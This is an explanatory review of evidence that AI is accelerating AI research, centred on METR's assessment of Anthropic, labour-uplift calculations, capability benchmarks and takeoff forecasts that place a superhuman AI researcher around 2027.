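It is also unclear whether the pace changed at all or Anthropic just made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one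 was about 15. Under dprkay's version, the index would rise about 24 points in the next year, not far below the 29 on METR's line.

All these figures are for what METR calls well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or another model can grade. METR was unsure how well they apply to messier work. Even for graded tasks, the team did not all agree, though most members settled on a figure of about two.

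### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

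In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. This surprised the forecasters enough that they moved their dates sharply earlier. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

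For now, AI speeds up AI research mainly by helping people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following 12 months.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of particular bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Before METR had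 reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR stated its main conclusions despite the redactions, and it told readers where those conclusions depended on hidden evidence. But readers largely have to trust METR's judgement to get from "progress has doubled" to "AI caused most of it".

### What Anthropic had said in August

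METR published a companion piece on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown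 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

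Who is right could depend on the choice of baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's own record from March 2024 to October 2025, and listed an unusually slow stretch in that record as one reason its estimate might be too high. Against a faster baseline, the same progress might not meet the threshold.

### From double the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have speeded up the researchers themselves by much more, because their work is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra estimates the labour uplift in three steps, each with its own assumption:

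1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithmic efficiency must supply the whole speed-up in effective compute. If it used to supply half of the growth, measured in logarithms, it now has to grow three times as fast, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If it used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
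2. Labour and experiment compute are equally important to finding better algorithms, and AI adds only to labour. Research effort then follows √(*KL*), the formula from the bottleneck debate with σ equal to 1, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. That makes the uplift four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra suggests, the uplift may need to be about ten times.

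Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The figure means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, as if everything they did, including thinking and talking, were ten times faster. A team of ten would get less done, because people get in one another's way.

The second assumption matters a great deal. If compute and labour are harder or easier to substitute for each other than Cotra supposes, the required uplift changes:

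| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 (Cotra) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | No amount is enough | 4.5× | 4× | 3.3× |
| 2.5 times | No amount is enough | 7.7× | 6.3× | 4.7× |
| 3 times | No amount is enough | 12× | 9× | 6.1× |

If AI labour did produce the speed-up METR found, the severe version of the compute bottleneck (σ = 0.5) is wrong. Davidson (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Updates from METR report*, but adds that a milder bottleneck, which would cap progress at several times today's pace, has not yet been tested.

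The third step is harder to quantify. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's combined research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. This calculation assumes Anthropic needed similar growth just to keep its old pace. If AI had put Anthropic's algorithms three months ahead of where they would otherwise be, that would have taken three months' extra growth in inputs, or 1.34 times as much. Getting all of that from labour would take 1.34², or 1.8, times the labour, which raises an uplift of 6.3 to about 11. The figure would be 20 if the algorithms were six months ahead and 64 if they were a year ahead.

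If Anthropic made two years' progress in one, it would be at least a year ahead. Nobody there reports an uplift near 64, so at least one of the assumptions must not hold over a period that long. Perhaps better algorithms were easier to find than usual, or perhaps other inputs grew faster as well as labour.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second explanation. A company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments, and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold above trend, so does progress. Labour therefore needs to rise only 2.5-fold, rather than about sixfold as in Cotra's second step. AI labour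 then directly supplies 55% of the acceleration in algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, but Tadepalli calculates that it supplies less than half of the whole acceleration.

This changes what the doubling implies for takeoff. If a company bought more chips because AI made them more useful, it can in one sense attribute the whole acceleration to AI. But the part that came from the extra chips would not continue if the number of chips were fixed, which is the case that matters for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

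### Can the feedback sustain itself?

In September, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues used existing data to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calibration, this requires each extra point of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated, from the uplift that engineers report, that each point gained since the launch of coding agents has raised productivity by about 9%.

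The 15% is in effect how much harder each point makes further progress. If productivity rises 9% with each point while difficulty rises 15%, the pace of progress falls by about 5% per point. After 14 points, roughly a year's progress on the public index, the pace would be a little under half its starting level, assuming no growth in staff or chips. If productivity rose 20% per point instead, the pace would be 1.8 times its starting level.

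A tenfold uplift can be compatible with a feedback loop too weak to keep acceleration going by itself, because Cotra estimates how large the uplift is, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much it grows with each point. If Anthropic's uplift rose from none to tenfold over the 29 points gained in the past year, it grew about 8% per point, close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues found. If "productivity" must cover the whole research process, including experiments, a tenfold labour uplift counts as only 3.2 times by Cotra's formula, or 4% per point. These figures are rough because AECI and the public index may not have identical scales, but they show that AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace even with a feedback loop that weak.

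The timing of the uplift matters more than its size. If AI had already doubled researchers' output by October 2025, the remaining fivefold rise would be under 6% per point. If almost all of the tenfold rise came in the second half of the year, it would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Lifland and colleagues think that each point has recently been adding more uplift than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the return had been increasing, and would not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

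Cotra and Davidson disagree mainly about what comes next. Cotra expects each improvement in AI to speed up researchers further, and warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, and breaks the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He revised his estimate of the first stage sharply upward and the other two only slightly, and concluded that the process "could still go either way".

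He also points out that the evidence still matters even if one doubts AI's role. If the pace of progress has doubled without much extra labour from AI, then ordinary research must have become more productive, unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up. More productive research would strengthen the feedback loop once AI took over the research.

### What the companies measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

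The share of work that Claude leads has risen sharply, but it is a poor measure of uplift. If Claude leads 26% of the work and people lead 74%, the total is only 1.35 times the part people lead. Any uplift near tenfold would have to come mostly from AI helping with the work people still lead. The share could also grow because Claude takes on many small tasks that nobody would have bothered to do before.

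Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. The lab attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and more organizational investment.

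A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. His claim could be compatible with the October figures if AI is supplying much of the extra research effort that a laboratory needs each year just to keep a steady pace. DeepMind's assessment could equally have been out of date, or the chief executive and the measurement team may use the same words differently.

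Anthropic's doubling may therefore not be typical of the industry. Its models may be better at research, or it may have reorganized its work around them sooner. Differences between Anthropic's and DeepMind's internal indices could also explain some of the gap. No outside group has examined DeepMind the way METR examined Anthropic.

### Code is cheap to count

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that this implied a more than twofold researcher uplift from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagreed.

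Kwa argues that the extra code must be very valuable to researchers, without equating code with research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double their results, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. If they write eight times as much, they must be using code in place of other work, for instance by trying many versions of an idea they would once have thought through first.

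That holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Readers of Kwa also suggested that much of the new code may be wasted, because code now takes so little effort to produce. One said that AI let their team test product ideas more quickly, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

The amount of code has since grown faster than any plausible measure of research. Anthropic said in a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, a 45-fold labour uplift would make overall progress almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate.

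The gap between code and finished products is easier to see outside the AI labs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A release requires someone to decide what to build and to test it. AI research has a similar gap between writing an experiment and learning something from it.

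### Feeling faster

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers felt that AI had made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Those developers used the tools of early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up developers today. It is better evidence that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed, and can even get the direction wrong. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools and found some evidence of a speed-up, but considered the data very weak. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. It is also hard to measure how long one task took when a developer has several AI agents working at once. METR still thought, mainly from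 talking to participants, that AI helped developers more than it had a year before.

METR (2026) then surveyed people about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question. The difference makes sense because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing when they took longer. A researcher who can make a chart in two minutes instead of 20 may make ten and learn little more than from the first.

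Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. In October, employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that it matches the tenfold estimate surprisingly well, but the match is less impressive because the polls didn't ask about the same thing.

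When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter test. The test is whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. Redwood thought Mythos very unlikely to meet that standard. By Amdahl's law, if coding is half of a researcher's job, coding 12 times as fast makes the researcher less than twice as fast overall.

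METR (2026) judged that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR later concluded that roughly this had happened.

### The sceptics and a better experiment

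In a September critique, Naam compared time horizons with AI's performance on the real work of OpenAI's and Google's staff, and reached a more sceptical view of such claims. If models can reliably handle only much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmarks suggest, a doubling on AECI might mean a far smaller gain in useful research. METR's results don't rule this out, because they cover only well-specified tasks.

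However, AI can have a short horizon on real work and still provide a large uplift. Suppose a job consists of 30 steps that each take a person ten minutes, and AI can attempt each step almost instantly. If a person spends two minutes checking each step and has to redo one in ten by hand, the job takes an hour and a half instead of five hours, even though the AI could almost never finish it alone. Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against claims that AI can soon replace researchers than against the claim that it already helps them.

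The pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much faster people work with a newer model, without relying on self-reports or counts of code. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

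This trial compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because it has a single number to improve and an automatic way to check it. But the method measures the quality of the result per hour of human work, and METR could repeat it with each new model to show how quickly the uplift grows. Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate that growth from engineers' reports.

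## Would AI that outdoes human researchers outdo people at everything else?

Many AI research tasks are easy to check automatically, but most other work is not. An AI system could therefore pass the best human researchers at improving AI and still be mediocre at designing a house or negotiating a contract.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. In their model, the feedback loop in AI research runs only through the narrow capabilities. They call this clean split a strong simplification, because a narrow acceleration would probably also include mathematics and much of programming.

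### When research speeds up and everything else slows down

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms carries over to them. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes four months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last. The first doubling adds eight points to a score for broad ability, but each later one adds only half as many points as the one before:

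| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken | Gain in broad ability | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Second | 3 months | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Third | 2.3 months | 2 points | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 1.7 months | 1 point | 0.6 |

AI research gets faster with each doubling, yet broad ability improves more and more slowly. If each doubling instead added 80% as many points to broad ability as the last, broad ability would accelerate too, because the gains would shrink more slowly than the time between doublings.

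In general, broad capabilities accelerate if *E* + *s* is above 1. *E* is the total strength of the feedback loops in AI research, from the test described earlier, and *s* is the percentage change in the carry-over when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. In the table, *E* is 1.42 and *s* is −1, so the sum is only 0.42. If gains shrink to 80% each time, *s* is −0.32 and the sum is 1.09.

Cunningham and colleagues think *s* is close to zero for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen by nearly the same amount each time compute has grown by a given factor. But the index consists of benchmarks, so this is weak evidence about work that is hard to benchmark. They suspect the carry-over could fall for such work because there is too little data to learn it from.

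### Who marks the work?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs a quick, reliable way to mark answers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had no such method for *Remote Labor Index*, a test they built from paid freelance work. They tried writing a detailed marking scheme for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They paid people to judge the work instead, and each judgement took an average of 11.4 minutes.

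Having people mark the work is practical for a test but very slow for training. If a model made sixteen attempts at each project, one person would need about three hours to mark them. At that rate, marking 10,000 projects would take about 15 years of full-time work, whereas a program can check sixteen answers to a maths problem against the right one almost instantly. AI graders could save much of this time, but only if they judged the work about as well as people do.

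The same difficulty arises within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures, which is harder to test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes coding agents as speeding up AI research but performing unevenly.

### From six freelance projects to almost a hundred

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects in areas such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any files needed, and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good.

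In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Across all the agents, graders found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Many agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

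By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, achieved by Fable 5.2 and reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. People mark this test, so the sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that AI is also improving at work a computer can't mark.

It doesn't show why AI improved at freelance work. Better general methods may have carried over, or the companies may have paid experts to produce training material for that work. In the second case, broad progress could depend on how quickly the companies can buy such material, and automating algorithm research would speed it up much less.

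AI performance also still varied widely between kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier but failed about four in five of the index's freelance projects. Even a perfect score on the index would leave out a lot of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve dealing with the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. However, a second human freelancer would probably not match the first one's work every time, so human level on the index is likely below 100%.

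### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

A system that can do a hard task once may still fail at an easy one that it has to get right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote questions that at least one model in a panel got wrong, then kept those that at least three out of four people could answer unaided.

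The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers every question six times. From those answers the researchers calculate a strict score, which is the chance that the model would get all four questions right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The last two columns give the strict score for particular kinds of question:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Strict score | Strict score, maths and symbols | Strict score, vision |
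|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

The five best of the 18 models averaged about 97% on a single try and 86% on the strict score. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only about 60% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions, some of which they get wrong every time.

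Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and thinking for longer hardly helped with these. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on maths and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions.

This is good evidence that AI abilities are uneven, but it doesn't support the explanation based on checkable answers. A program can check a count of coffee mugs as easily as a sum, yet models are still worse at counting the mugs. Something else must be holding back their vision, and it may be easier to fix, since Fable 5.2's strict score on vision is twice its predecessor's.

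The exam is also a poor guide to how AI compares with people. One person on a single try got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models, and nobody asked people to answer sixteen times. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models had failed them, so models should be more reliable on ordinary ones. The exam also doesn't predict which models do well at freelance work, since Fable 5.2 ranks below GPT-6 Astra on the exam but completed about twice as many of the freelance projects.

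### Could better AI researchers close the gaps?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are studying whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, which they think most tests of recursive self-improvement miss. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents wrote.

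Those results date from July, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The freelance scores already show that AI is improving at open-ended work. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because the best maths scores are so close to the maximum that they can hardly rise, even if AI's real lead in mathematics keeps growing.

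People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that every remaining weakness is a problem for AI researchers to solve. A human apprentice learns a trade from a few examples and occasional criticism, without thousands of automatically marked attempts, so some method of learning that way must exist. Superhuman AI researchers working much faster than people might soon find it. Cunningham and colleagues allow that an AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and that narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

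AI's research judgement also seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Finding a new way to learn is open-ended research, the kind AI has been worst at. A system that excels at making measurable improvements might make many of them without ever finding the method that would make it good at anything else. Running more copies of the model might not help, because they would share its blind spots.

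However, AI may not need a new way of learning to close the gaps. Existing methods and largely human-led research raised the best freelance score from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. If the same methods keep working, automated researchers would only have to apply them faster. For superhuman AI researchers to remain mediocre at most other work, something would have to stop those gains, such as a shortage of expert data. There is no direct evidence either way, because no AI system has yet taken over the research.

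### How fast would physical technology move?

Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work in every field. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by Cotra, suggests measuring takeoff by what would happen next in batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and similar fields. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. Cotra supposes for illustration that the automation happens in 2028, and describes three expectations:

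- On the fast view, AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. That AI then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that people would have needed centuries for.
- On the slow view, progress keeps accelerating only once machines also do the physical work of making AI, including its chips. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years, and people outside the AI companies see signs of it earlier.
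- Many sceptics expect hardly any takeoff. Research might go modestly faster, or AI might only make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

The size of the speed-up depends mainly on how much physical testing better thinking can replace. Suppose a new type of battery takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and twelve six-month rounds of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking instant, development still takes six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. If AI also chooses prototypes so well that two rounds are enough, development takes one year, which is ten times as fast.

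A century of progress in six months would require a 200-fold speed-up, which would shrink the ten-year project to about 18 days. Better choices alone couldn't achieve that if each round of testing still took six months. AI would need simulations good enough to replace nearly all the tests, or much faster ways to build and test things. The fast view therefore depends on a strong claim about what intelligence can do, and performance on software tasks is only indirect evidence for that claim.

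### Disagreements about ability and about its effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe how quickly people and organizations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind invention.

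This claim can hold even if AI is powerful. In Kapoor and colleagues' main example, AI might well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulations. They also ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make trials faster. They criticize both people who assume superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

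Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers next year could accept all of that. On those points, the two sides would agree about what AI can do and disagree only about how soon hospitals, regulators and employers will act on it. Their disagreements about capability are over whether AI can do open-ended research, whether skill at AI research will carry over to other work, and how far simulation can replace experiments.

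The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to separate. The 2025 essay discusses a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed much worse in practice than in its developer's own tests. A hospital that refused to use such a tool might look slow to adopt AI, when the tool just wasn't good enough. And if AI could predict a drug's effects perfectly, trials would be scientifically unnecessary, but regulators would still want proof that the predictions were right, and that proof would probably have to come from trials.

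AI companies face much less of this delay in their own research, because they can start using a new model internally as soon as they trust it. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the wider economy even if AI research accelerates sharply. Whether slow adoption there would make the acceleration manageable depends partly on how fast physical technology advances. Planned Obsolescence points out that if a six-month lead in AI brought a lead of centuries in weapons technology, one country could probably impose its will on the rest. Rivals would have time to respond if physical technology still took years to catch up with the software.

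## What do the forecasting models predict, and how have they fared?

Forecasters feed quantities like these into simulations that produce dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 model predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive work by about 2040. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to take over AI research completely, would arrive in 2027. The dates differ partly because they are for different milestones. The rest of the gap comes from faster progress than the forecasters assumed and from repeated changes to the models.

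### Davidson's compute model

Davidson's model treats ability as a matter of effective compute. Written as a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Set the effective compute needed to train AI that could do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Set how much less would be enough for 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times less, or 10³² operations. The requirements for 40% or 60% of tasks lie in between.
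3. For each year, work out how much spending adds to the stock of chips, the quality of chips and the efficiency of algorithms, with ideas getting harder to find.
4. Let AI do whatever share of the research tasks it can manage by then, which speeds up the next year's progress.
5. Note when effective compute passes 10³² and when it passes 10³⁶. The time between the two dates is the length of takeoff.

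To close a 10,000-fold gap in three years, effective compute has to grow about 21.5-fold a year. Davidson thought it would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and might grow 100-fold. The gap would close in 5.7 years at the fivefold rate and in two years at the 100-fold rate. In the simulations, AI's contribution to research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The length of takeoff depends most directly on the size of the gap, which is largely a guess. Davidson's estimates ranged from tenfold to a billionfold. At 21.5-fold growth a year, closing the gap would take nine months at the low end and almost seven years at the high end. The argument for a small gap compares human and chimpanzee brains. People have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and a model with three times the parameters and three times the training text needs only about ten times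 the compute. The argument for a large gap is that AI's memory and speed might let it do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest.

Davidson's probabilities also change with the total requirement and with the choice of tasks to count:

| Version | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Full automation needs 10³¹ operations, not 10³⁶ | 40% | 70% | 90% |
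| Clock runs from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10% | 30% | 70% |

A lower requirement shortens takeoff because AI reaches the 20% mark while companies can still expand training quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The last row shows longer takeoffs because Davidson expected AI to automate its own field first. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, so the takeoff period measured for AI research would have started some time earlier.

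The model's dates turned out too late. Davidson had guessed that investors would start investing heavily in AI only around 2034. With up-to-date figures for compute and algorithms, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. A rough calculation gives similar dates. Grok 4's training run in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms had become six times as efficient every year since 2020, that run was equivalent to about 4 × 10³⁰ operations in Davidson's units. If effective compute then grew 30-fold a year, it would pass 10³² in mid-2026 and 10³⁶ in early 2029. If efficiency had instead tripled every year and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would pass 10³⁶ in mid-2031. These dates don't include any speedup from automation.

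### From efficiency to research taste

In a 2025 Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI already does all AI research and estimated how far AI could then advance through better software alone. Their estimate depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, on the returns to research effort, *r*, and on how far software is from its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would.

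Forethought estimates *r* mainly from how much more cheaply AI reaches a fixed level of performance, and converts every improvement into extra workers. The AI Futures Project considers that an unnatural unit. Its own model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and runs in three stages:

1. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach a length that the forecasters think corresponds to an Automated Coder. At that point a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones.
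2. Coding is now nearly free, so progress depends on experiment compute and taste. The stage ends when AI taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. How fast depends on whether its taste improves more quickly than ideas get harder to find.

In the median run of the December 2025 model, if only AI's research taste improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first took four months, five would take about two and a half years. In the group's earlier model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which would put all five within a year. The doublings do get shorter in 38% of the new model's runs, and in the rest, growing compute can still lead to superintelligence, but more slowly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters,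 gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become unhappy with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. It gave most weight instead to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028. Time horizons and AI company revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They also began to simulate the leading company's training runs, which made very fast takeoffs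 less likely in their forecasts.

### The revision of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of one before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

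They tried several ways of extrapolating:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each capability point adds | July or December 2027 |
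| A toy model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The date in the first row is based on progress continuing at its recent pace, with no feedback loop to speed it up, so a reader who doubts that AI caused the acceleration could still accept it. The two dates in the fourth row differ only in the assumption behind them about whether AI was already helping noticeably a year earlier.

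For the last row, the forecasters ran the model many times with different settings and discarded every run that did not match METR's figure. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 runs in 1,000 would match, and those tend to be the runs in which AI is already a good researcher. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because such runs are growing less steeply.

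If a model gave a 4% chance to what then happened, events may have followed one of its rarer paths, but the model or the measurement may also be wrong. Filtering the model's runs assumes that events followed a rarer path. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, AI's 80% share would be a factor of only 1.23. Many more of the model's runs would presumably have passed a filter set at that level.

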